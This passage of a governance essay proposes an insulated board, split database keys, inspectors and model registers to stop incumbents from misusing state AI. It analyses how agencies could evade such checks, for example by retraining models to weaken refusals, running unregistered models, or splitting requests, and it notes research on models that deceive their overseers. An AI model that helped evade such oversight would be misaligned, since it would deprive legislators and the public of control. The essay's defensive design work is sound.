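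More independent authorities got better ratings, even after Koop and Hanretty allowed for staff numbers, legal powers and the general effectiveness of each country's government. An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of earning four stars or more. Moving its independence from average to the top fifth raised that chance to just over 40%. Raising its accountability by a similar amount instead cut the chance from 20% to about 12%, though this effect was not statistically significant in every version of the test. Accountability also did not reliably make independence more effective.

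The result supports insulation, but with many exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office received five stars despite having one of the lower independence scores, while Turkey's authority had one of the higher scores and received three. Only about one in seven of the experts the publication approached replied. Many raters also belong to the same profession as the people they rate, so an authority captured by that profession might still get good ratings.

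The finding on accountability mostly concerns routine paperwork, such as annual plans, budgets and reports, and has little bearing on whether legislators should examine individual cases. Koop and Hanretty suggest that the paperwork wastes time, or that authorities adjust their decisions to please the politicians who will read it. They would still keep some accountability for the sake of democratic legitimacy. They also warn that capture is more likely in bodies that regulate a single industry than in competition authorities, which deal with the whole economy. That warning may apply to an AI board, which would deal with a handful of suppliers and agencies.

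### Hoover's FBI

J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in 1972, kept secret files on legislators, which competition authorities don't do. He had no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so his independence was entirely informal.

A Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated the FBI and other agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that FBI headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files (*Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, 1976). The bureau investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organization, for Communist ties for over 25 years, although a report in the first year had found that the NAACP avoided Communists. In 1962 the bureau opened an investigation of Martin Luther King's organization because it suspected two of his associates, according to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. Two years later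 it sent King an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself.

Presidents of both parties used the FBI's files. In 1964 an aide to Lyndon Johnson asked for a check on everyone in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's election opponent. In 1968 Johnson had the bureau look up phone calls by the Republican candidate for vice president. The bureau also volunteered political gossip. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* concluded that these favors entrenched the bureau whichever party was in power. Legislators knew that the bureau might have damaging information about them too. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could compromise them as effectively as surveillance itself.

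Nicholas Katzenbach, a former attorney general, told the Church Committee that Hoover was "uniquely successful in having it both ways". A nominal superior took responsibility for Hoover's work, and Hoover's popularity protected him from that superior. Former attorneys general said they would never have permitted the worst operations if they had known of them, but they seldom tried to find out. When the Justice Department finally examined the FBI's program for disrupting political groups, it agreed to work from the bureau's own summaries. GAO auditors did not get proper access to the investigative files either.

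J. Edgar Hoover's career is difficult for both sides to explain. An unelected official gained power over elected ones, but presidents could have dismissed him and instead used his services. In 1976 Congress limited later FBI directors to a single ten-year term, which prevents a director from staying for decades but still lets the president dismiss one early.

A lawyer reminded the Church Committee that Francis Biddle, attorney general in the 1940s, had warned about the FBI, a "great machine of detection" with 10 million personal files. Clerks had to search those files by name, but whoever commands a state AI system could have it read everything the government holds on every legislator and rank the results. Even an inspector would have some of J. Edgar Hoover's advantage, because the inspector could see from activity logs whom the government has searched for and sometimes what it found. Legislators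 might hesitate to question a board that keeps such logs.

### Armies with privileges

J. Edgar Hoover mostly traded information for support. The gravest danger is an insulated body that controls armed force and overrides elected governments, a position some armies have held by law.

When Chile returned to democracy in March 1990, General Augusto Pinochet, the departing dictator, remained head of the army for eight years. The constitution his regime had written in 1980 barred the new president from dismissing him and made the armed forces guarantors of the country's institutions. It also added nine appointed senators to the 38 elected ones. The governing coalition had won 22 of the elected seats, but the appointed senators gave the right-wing opposition a majority. In May 1993, after news that a court had reopened a case about army payments to Pinochet's son, soldiers in combat dress gathered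 at army headquarters near the presidential palace. Two years later, the next president had government lawyers drop the case.

Myanmar's generals protected themselves more thoroughly. Their 2008 constitution reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers whom the commander-in-chief chooses. Important amendments need more than three-quarters of the votes, so the army can block any reduction in its powers. The commander-in-chief also picks the ministers of defense, border affairs and home affairs, who together control the troops and the police.

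In March 2020 the military officers in Myanmar's parliament defeated an attempt to shrink their share of the seats. The governing party won a landslide that November. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained the president and Aung San Suu Kyi, the party's leader. The constitution let only a president hand emergency powers to the army, so a vice president whom the officers had nominated became acting president and handed them over.

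Elected politicians can take such privileges away, but in Chile it took them 15 years. Amendments in 2005 abolished the appointed senators, let the president dismiss military commanders and ended the army's role as guarantor. The right had blocked these changes for years. By 2005, Pinochet's arrest in London and the discovery of his secret American bank accounts had discredited him. Center-left presidents had begun to fill some of the appointed seats, so the right no longer gained much from keeping them. The army's legal share of the state copper company's export revenue lasted until Congress replaced it in 2019.

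These armies already had the guns when they wrote their privileges into law, whereas a legislature would be creating an AI board from nothing. But their history is a strong reason never to give a body that controls armed force a say over changes to its own powers.

### Could a body with only a veto rule?

Pinochet and Myanmar's generals needed thousands of soldiers to obey them. A board that commands capable police or military AI might need only a majority of its own members to agree, which is three people on a five-member board. Like an incumbent with such AI, the board would no longer depend on subordinates who might refuse orders, and its members would never face an election.

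| What happens | Body with command power | Body with veto power |
|---|---|---|
| Its members want to seize power | They can order the systems to act | They can stop the systems but need someone else to act |
| An incumbent captures it | The incumbent gains control of the systems | The incumbent loses a check but gains no new system |
| Its members favor one party | They can search the other party's records | They can block searches of their own side |
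| Its members stop cooperating | The systems stop, or act against the government | Lawful work stops |

A veto is safer, but it can cause dangerous paralysis. In 18th-century Poland, any member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid members to do so, and no session between 1736 and 1763 passed any laws. A hostile government would have a similar reason to bribe or blackmail members of a board that could switch off a country's cyber defenses.

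A veto holder can favor one party by blocking more actions against it than against its rival, so the common claim that a veto holder can paralyze but never rule is too strong. Suppose one in ten politicians in each of two parties is corrupt, and an anti-corruption agency asks a board for permission to search the finances of 100 politicians from each party. The board approves 90 searches of the first party and 30 of the second. If the corrupt politicians are evenly spread, the agency exposes nine in the first party and three in the second. Voters will conclude that the first party is three times as corrupt. The board will have caused this without ordering a single search, and it could give a plausible reason for each refusal.

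A selective veto has decided who governs a country. Thailand's army took power in 2014, and for five years its 2017 constitution let 250 senators chosen by the junta vote with the 500-seat elected house to select the prime minister. In 2023 Move Forward, a party that wanted to curb the army, won the most seats. Its eight-party coalition held 312 seats, but only 13 senators voted for its candidate, who fell 51 votes short. The second-largest party then left the coalition, allied with parties close to the army, and won the post with many senators' votes. The senators could not have installed a prime minister by themselves, but they could withhold their votes until there was a candidate they accepted, and they did.

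A board could bargain in the same way, by approving a search the government badly wants in return for the government dropping an inquiry into the board's friends. But it could only rule on requests brought to it, so if the agency never asked to search the second party, the board could not make it do so. Unlike a private favor from Hoover, a pattern of refusals also leaves records that outsiders could compare if they had access to them.

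### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has tried to work out when a democracy may give power to people whom voters can't remove. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that expertise is not a good enough reason, because experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. The better reason, in his view, is to make a promise believable. His *Unelected Power* (2018) lists three tests for whether to delegate at all.

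The public must broadly agree on the purpose of unelected control. Almost nobody wants high inflation, and probably few people want the government to search tax returns for its opponents' secrets. But people disagree deeply about how closely the police should watch protests or enforce immigration law. General control of state AI therefore doesn't meet this condition, though a veto over a few widely condemned uses could.

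Politicians must have trouble keeping their promises, a test that state AI passes easily.

An unelected board must not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Commanding police or military AI would require such choices. Even a veto would require them if the board had to decide how many false accusations to accept for a successful search. Legislators could make that choice themselves, for example by banning any search expected to flag more than ten innocent people for each offender. A search expected to find 200 frauds and wrongly flag 5,000 people would break the rule, and the board would only have to check the estimate.

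Tucker adds conditions on how to design the body:

- Legislators must set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Tucker thinks bank supervision often fails here, because supervisors can't publish what they know about a bank until it collapses. He calls this a "trust us" regime. Secret uses of AI fail more badly.
- Members must deliberate and have one vote each. An AI board could easily do this.
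- The body must not restrict people's freedoms more than its task requires, and courts should look harder at its decisions when basic rights are at stake. Most serious uses of state AI affect such rights, but secrecy would keep many cases out of court.
- It must publish the principles it will follow. An AI board could do so, but if Peterson's model of political turnover is right, clear principles would also teach a new government which contested requests will pass.
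- It must be open enough for legislators to judge whether to keep it. Published totals and classified briefings would meet this condition only in part.
- Everyone must know in advance what happens in an emergency, and elected politicians must approve any extension of the body's powers. For state AI those politicians would have to be legislators, because the incumbent may have caused the emergency, as Yoon did.
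- A body with several missions must have a good reason to combine them, and a separate committee for each. Tax, policing and war have little in common besides the software, so a single board for all state AI fails.

Tucker also thinks generals may press their private advice on politicians harder than central bankers should, because politicians can dismiss generals. Pinochet had both a general's troops and a central banker's job security. A protected board with command over military AI would also have both armed force and job security.

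Katz and Miran share many of Tucker's worries but doubt that politicians will soon agree on such limits. A narrow veto may not require agreement on all of those limits. Tucker accepts that fair adjudication can justify insulating a body, but not letting that same body write rules. A body that only checks whether each proposed search complies with a statute does much the same work as a judge, and democracies already let unelected judges do that work.

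## How an insulated body for state AI could be designed

A body that only checks searches against a statute has one power over a few parts of a state AI system. Someone also has to hold the model weights, chips, logs and off switch, and a veto does little if the incumbent's own staff hold all of them. In one workable design, elected leaders keep command of the system, but an insulated body can veto a short list of dangerous uses. The legislature writes the rules, and separate inspectors read the logs.

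### A holder for each lever

| Lever | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the system tasks | Elected leaders and their officials | Voters can punish them, and operations need one chain of command |
| Approving listed high-risk uses | Insulated body | It can refuse a use but can't start one |
| Rules on permitted uses and on what models must refuse | Legislature | These are choices about values, and a president can't withdraw a statute |
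| Daily instructions to the model | The agency, with copies to the inspectors | They change too often for outside approval |
| Weights | The agency or its supplier | More copies would mean more chances of theft |
| Keys to sensitive databases | The agency and the insulated body's keyholders together | A model can't search records it can't open |
| Chips | The agency, with separate machines for the inspectors | An agency could otherwise starve its auditors of computing power |
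| Activity logs | Inspectors | The agency may want to delete them |
| Off switch | The agency for a whole system, the insulated body only for a listed use | No outsider should be able to turn off a country's cyber defenses |

Elected leaders keep command of the state's AI systems, even though the design is meant to restrain them. The state still has to collect taxes and send out patrols, and whoever gives those orders should answer to voters.

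Much depends on which uses need the body's approval. An agency can rename a purpose, so the statute should define these uses by what the system opens or does:

- a search that could return records on more than 1,000 people
- any search for a legislator, candidate, judge, election official or journalist
- any ranking of people by their political activity
- armed machines operating inside the country
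- retraining that changes what a model refuses to do

Calling a search "data quality testing" would not hide it from inspectors, because the database would still log the records it opened. Ranking is harder to detect because the database logs only which records a system opened, so inspectors would have to look for rankings in the system's outputs.

The list has to be short. If a system handled a million queries a day and one in 20,000 needed approval, the body would receive 350 requests a week, about four times as many as the Dutch review board handles.

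The legislature should write the rules because a president can change any rule the executive wrote for itself. An executive order already requires AI in the US government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and Forethought wants Congress to refine those requirements and enact them by statute. It also suggests requiring models to refuse to help undermine the constitutional order, though it admits that this is hard to assess. In one scenario from Forethought's paper on coups, a popular president demands AI systems that put presidential directives first and check only minimally for legality. Officials resign in protest, the courts allow the systems under pressure, and the systems replace the staff. A statute passed beforehand would at least give those courts a clear rule to apply.

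Congress could go further and approve each system individually for certain jobs, an option the Lawfare agenda raises. The agenda also asks how legislators could make informed judgments about a system's safety. They would probably do better to approve categories of use and leave the testing to inspectors. The inspectors would keep a fingerprint of each approved model, a short number computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. If the running model's fingerprint didn't match, they would know the agency had swapped or retrained it.

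Military operations abroad would stay outside the veto, so the legislature would have to limit them in advance. Some of those limits may have to stay secret, since an enemy who knew exactly when a weapon would not fire could exploit the rule. A cross-party committee could still see the secret limits.

### The simpler alternatives

A government could instead give an independent agency everything in the table. Ministries would send requests to the agency, whose staff would run the searches. This would keep the incumbent's staff off the system entirely, put the country's scarce experts in one place, and make any AI search outside the agency plainly illegal. But the agency would have command power, so a majority of its members could direct searches at anyone, including the legislators who oversee them.

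Inspection alone is the cheapest option and the easiest to adopt, and it has by far the firmest legal footing in the United States. It causes no delays, and bad inspectors can do little damage, but inspectors also have no power to stop a search.

Splitting control among several institutions costs more than inspection and is slower than using a single agency. The institutions have to cooperate, and officials will complain, sometimes correctly, that nobody is in charge overall. The main advantage is that an incumbent who captures one institution still lacks something needed for the worst uses of the AI.

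### Filling the seats

Suppose the insulated body has seven members on 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years. A president who serves eight years fills four seats, which is a majority. With nine members on 18-year terms, a term still ends every two years and the president still fills four seats, but that is one short of a majority.

If the first vacancy comes a year after the inauguration, the others follow in years three, five and seven. The president therefore controls the seven-member body only in the last year in office, though that year includes the next election.

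These calculations assume that no member leaves early. On the seven-member body, one unexpected departure can give the president a majority in year five instead of year seven. On the nine-member body, five members have terms that outlast an eight-year presidency, and the president gets a majority if any one of them leaves early. If each has a 2% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one leaves within eight years is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. At 5% a year, it is 87%. Federal Reserve governors rarely serve their full 14 years, so the nine-member design offers much less protection than it first appears.

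An early resignation is dangerous when it opens a seat that the president would not otherwise have filled. Stephen Miran joined the Fed's board in 2025 after Adriana Kugler resigned nearly six months before her term ended, but her resignation only brought forward a vacancy that President Trump would have filled anyway. Limiting a replacement to the rest of the term shortens the damage but doesn't prevent it. A better rule would let a panel of senior judges fill any seat that falls vacant early, which would limit an eight-year president to four appointments.

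Longer terms make it more likely that members' technical knowledge will go out of date. A technologist appointed in 2008 for an 18-year term would have started before modern language models existed. Judges' skills go out of date more slowly, so the body could give long terms to its legal members and hire technologists for shorter periods as non-voting advisers.

Staggered terms also work badly where leaders face no term limit. Britain's Conservatives governed for 14 years from 2010, so they could have filled seven of nine seats. Such countries need to share each appointment between parties.

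*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a selection process for a private body that would regulate AI companies. A committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates. Each candidate would then need majority support from the board's industry members and, separately, from its independent members. For state AI, the two groups could be the governing party's legislators and the opposition's. The groups could deadlock, so the law would need a fallback, such as drawing a name from a list of retired judges.

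This method can't choose the founding members, because nobody is yet on the board to approve them. Thomas would have the statute either name them or set up a committee to select them. Staggered terms don't give protection at that stage either, because a president who creates a nine-member body and picks everyone on it has a majority until the fifth of those terms ends, roughly a decade later.

Thomas would let only the board remove its members. That stops the government from dismissing them, but a captured majority of five could expel the other four. Letting a court decide, on grounds written into the statute, would be safer for a body that can veto searches.

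If small panels heard requests, the president's appointees could have a majority on a panel even when they were a minority of the full body. Suppose the president has appointed four of the nine members, and five members drawn at random hear each request. The president's appointees would have a majority on 36% of panels. An agency that could withdraw a request and refile it before a new panel would have a 73% chance of getting a panel with such a majority within three tries. The same panel should therefore hear a request each time the agency refiles it.

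### Splitting the keys

The body's vote to refuse a search works only if database administrators cannot open the records themselves. In the split design, five people at different institutions hold keys, and the database opens for a listed search only after the body votes to approve it and at least three keyholders use their keys. The keyholders check that the query is the one the members approved, and they can refuse one that plainly breaks the statute. Cryptographers have had methods for splitting control of a key since the 1970s. In the better versions, each keyholder signs the particular query, so nobody assembles a complete key that could be copied and reused.

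Suppose each keyholder has a 20% chance of being captured, meaning that he or she would sign an illegal search if the incumbent asked. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three of the five are captured is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

The first term covers exactly three captured keyholders, who could be any of ten combinations, and the other terms cover four and five.

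Requiring more keys reduces this risk but makes lawful work easier to block. The table adds an invented 10% chance that each keyholder is unavailable or wrongly refuses when a lawful request arrives.

| Keys needed out of five | Enough keyholders are captured | Too few will sign a lawful request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

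Requiring three of the five keys seems a sensible compromise only if each keyholder's chance of being captured is independent of the others'. If one person appoints three or more of the keyholders, and capturing that person captures all their appointees, the risk rises from 5.8% to 20%, the same as with a single keyholder, because three keys open the database. If that person appoints only two, the risk rises to about 10%.

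Five keyholders appointed by different bodies still share a weakness if they all screen requests with the same AI model, because whoever retrains that model has in effect captured all five. The keyholders could instead use different software and come from the courts, the state auditor, the opposition, the government and a professional body.

The method also assumes that most keyholders have not been captured. If each has a 60% chance of being captured, the chance that at least three of the five are captured is 68%, so splitting the keys is slightly worse than relying on a single keyholder. Giving keys to the courts and the opposition does not help in a country where both have already submitted to the incumbent.

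### Inspectors inside the building

A small trial of inside inspectors, which AI companies began in fall 2026, offers some guidance on what access to negotiate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.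 Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first big test, three weeks later. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

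A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified withholding the material from the public but not from legislators, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

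OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more restrictive and involve four organizations. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the six, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may report that it declined.

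In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research nonprofit Transluce describes its access during the six-week pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board.

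Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that conversations with staff show outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

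*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made a more basic criticism a month before Anthropic announced the METR team. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's power to revoke that authority also weakens the comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

An inspector of state AI should have access by statute and be able to question any official without the agency listening. An agency will want to redact more than a company does, sometimes for good reasons, but it should not have the final say. A judge could rule on disputed redactions, and a cross-party committee could receive the unredacted report. The British committee is still trying to get an unredacted report from Anthropic. The statute should also give the inspector the right to disclose that something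 is missing. METR's readers know that they haven't seen most of the best evidence, whereas a report with undisclosed redactions would have misled them.

The insulated body should publish figures every quarter, including how many requests it received, changed and refused, and how often the government claimed an emergency. It should be more careful about publishing its reasoning in contested cases, because this could teach officials how to word the next request.

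### Money, empty seats and emergencies

Thomas would fund his proposed regulator through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with a minimum and maximum set by statute. A body overseeing state AI could instead receive a fixed share of the government's own AI spending, so that its budget grows with use. For example, half a percent of $4 billion would provide $20 million. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so this would cover 20 engineers and leave nothing for other staff. The drawbacks are that the body would gain financially from approving more AI, and that publishing its budget could reveal how much agencies spend on classified systems. A minimum in dollars would help protect the budget if prices fell or agencies moved spending off the books.

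The body also needs a rule for when it has too few members to meet. Suppose a nine-member body needs five members for a quorum, and a president nominates nobody. Four scheduled vacancies over eight years would leave five members, and one early departure would then leave the body unable to act. Letting listed uses continue without approval would reward the president for leaving seats empty. Stopping those uses would remove that incentive, but it would let an opposition that controls confirmations shut down lawful work by rejecting every nominee.

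Stopping is the better default for the listed uses, because most of them can wait. Existing approvals could run until they expire, and retired judges from a list drawn up in advance could step in after 30 days. Letting members stay until they are replaced is simpler, but an incumbent could then keep a friendly member for years by never naming a successor.

Emergencies need tighter limits than surveillance law usually sets, since an AI search can do harm within minutes. One member could be on call at all hours, with power to approve a search for up to ten named people for 12 hours. Only the named investigators would see the results, and the database would delete the results if the full body later refused approval. Searches for legislators, candidates, judges or election officials would always need the full vote and three keys. That delay could get a kidnapped legislator killed, so the law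 might let the police locate a person whose family or office has reported them missing.

Defending a network against an attack doesn't fit this procedure, so the body could approve a set of defensive actions in advance and review the log afterward. An agency that falsely claimed an emergency would lose the shortcut for 90 days, which should deter it more than a note in an annual report.

### Overrides, expiry dates and rival systems

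Legislators should be able to overrule the body, because otherwise its nine unelected members would have final authority. They should do this by changing the list of uses that need approval, never by approving a particular search. If legislators could approve particular searches, a majority could vote to investigate its opponents. In the United States, changing the list would require a statute, which the president can veto.

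In a parliamentary state, requiring a simple majority to override the body offers little protection. A British government with 400 of the 650 seats in the Commons could pass any override alone. If the law required two-thirds, the government would need 34 votes from other members, but it might change the law instead. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government repeatedly failed to get the two-thirds that a 2011 act required for an early election, then passed a short bill that needed only a simple majority. A supermajority rule is reliable only in a constitution that ordinary laws can't amend. In states without such a constitution, a compulsory 60-day delay before an override, with a published reason, would at least give voters and courts time to notice.

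To protect people, expiry dates should apply to permission for the listed uses, not the body itself, so that the government has to come back and argue for those uses. If the body expires after five years unless legislators renew it, an incumbent can get rid of it by doing nothing. The law should also end the permissions whenever the body ends.

An agency can still avoid all of this by using another model. The law therefore has to ban unregistered state AI systems, and the database has to reject queries from any system whose fingerprint isn't on the register. Thomas proposes a similar rule for models with public weights. Companies could deploy only registered models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained them to weaken their safeguards. An agency head could sign the same declaration.

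A register can't block a system that never touches a government database, such as a public model that a small unit runs on its own machines with data bought from a broker. Outsiders may also struggle to trace such a system's actions to the government, a problem the Lawfare agenda raises about AI agents that act online without revealing whom they work for. Inspectors would have to rely on contracts, invoices, electricity use and informants. Forethought wants to let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress, and suggests that civil society groups automatically track government purchases and reclassification decisions. A complete ban would slow harmless work, so small systems that handle no personal data could register with a one-page form.

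### An order to watch the opposition

Suppose a president is five months from an election and behind in the polls. The president's security adviser orders a police intelligence unit to use its AI system to combine the phone locations, tax returns and travel records of 300 opposition candidates and campaign staff, then rank these people by how damaging the findings are. In the written order, the adviser calls this an inquiry into foreign money.

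If the body can only inspect, the system finishes the search that night. Software may alert inspectors by morning, and they may understand what the search was for, but they can't make anyone delete the results. If the agency classifies the matter, the public may not hear of the search before the election, even as the president's allies leak embarrassing facts one at a time. If the inspectors can publish quickly, the president might lose the election over the scandal, and a president who expects this may never order the search. But inspection won't stop a president who thinks the information is worth the risk, or who can dismiss the inspectors first.

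An independent agency with full control offers much stronger protection at the start. The adviser has no credentials and can only ask for the search, and an honest agency refuses. But if the agency has seven members on 14-year terms, a president in the last year in office has appointed four of them. Those four can approve the search and tell the agency's own staff to run it, and no outside keyholder has to sign. The agency could also run such a search unprompted, to help a president it likes or to act against one it fears. Voters who found out could not remove the people responsible.

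Under the split design, the search is on the list of those that need a vote because it names candidates. The president has appointed four of the nine members, but the other five refuse. The keyholders won't sign without the members' approval, and the emergency shortcut doesn't apply to candidates, so the tax and travel databases stay closed.

The adviser then changes tactics and files 300 requests over several weeks, each naming one person and citing a suspicious donation. Some of the suspicions may be real. Members who see one request at a time might approve a tenth of them, which would give the president 30 files on opponents. To prevent this, the body has to count requests by party and compare them with similar requests about the president's own side. It would still have trouble telling whether the investigation is biased or the party really does have a problem with foreign money.

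If that fails, the unit can buy the phone locations from a broker and analyze them with a public model on its own computers. The ban on unregistered systems makes this a crime, but the insulated body has nothing to veto. The inspectors have no log to check, though they may find an invoice months later. In this case the split design does little better than inspection alone, except that the unit still cannot get the tax and travel records.

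The president's party could also use a majority in the legislature to take candidates off the list. It would have to do so in public, and with a 60-day delay the change would take effect about three months before the election. Courts might block it. If they didn't, the veto would end lawfully, and the unit could run the original search with the government's own keys.
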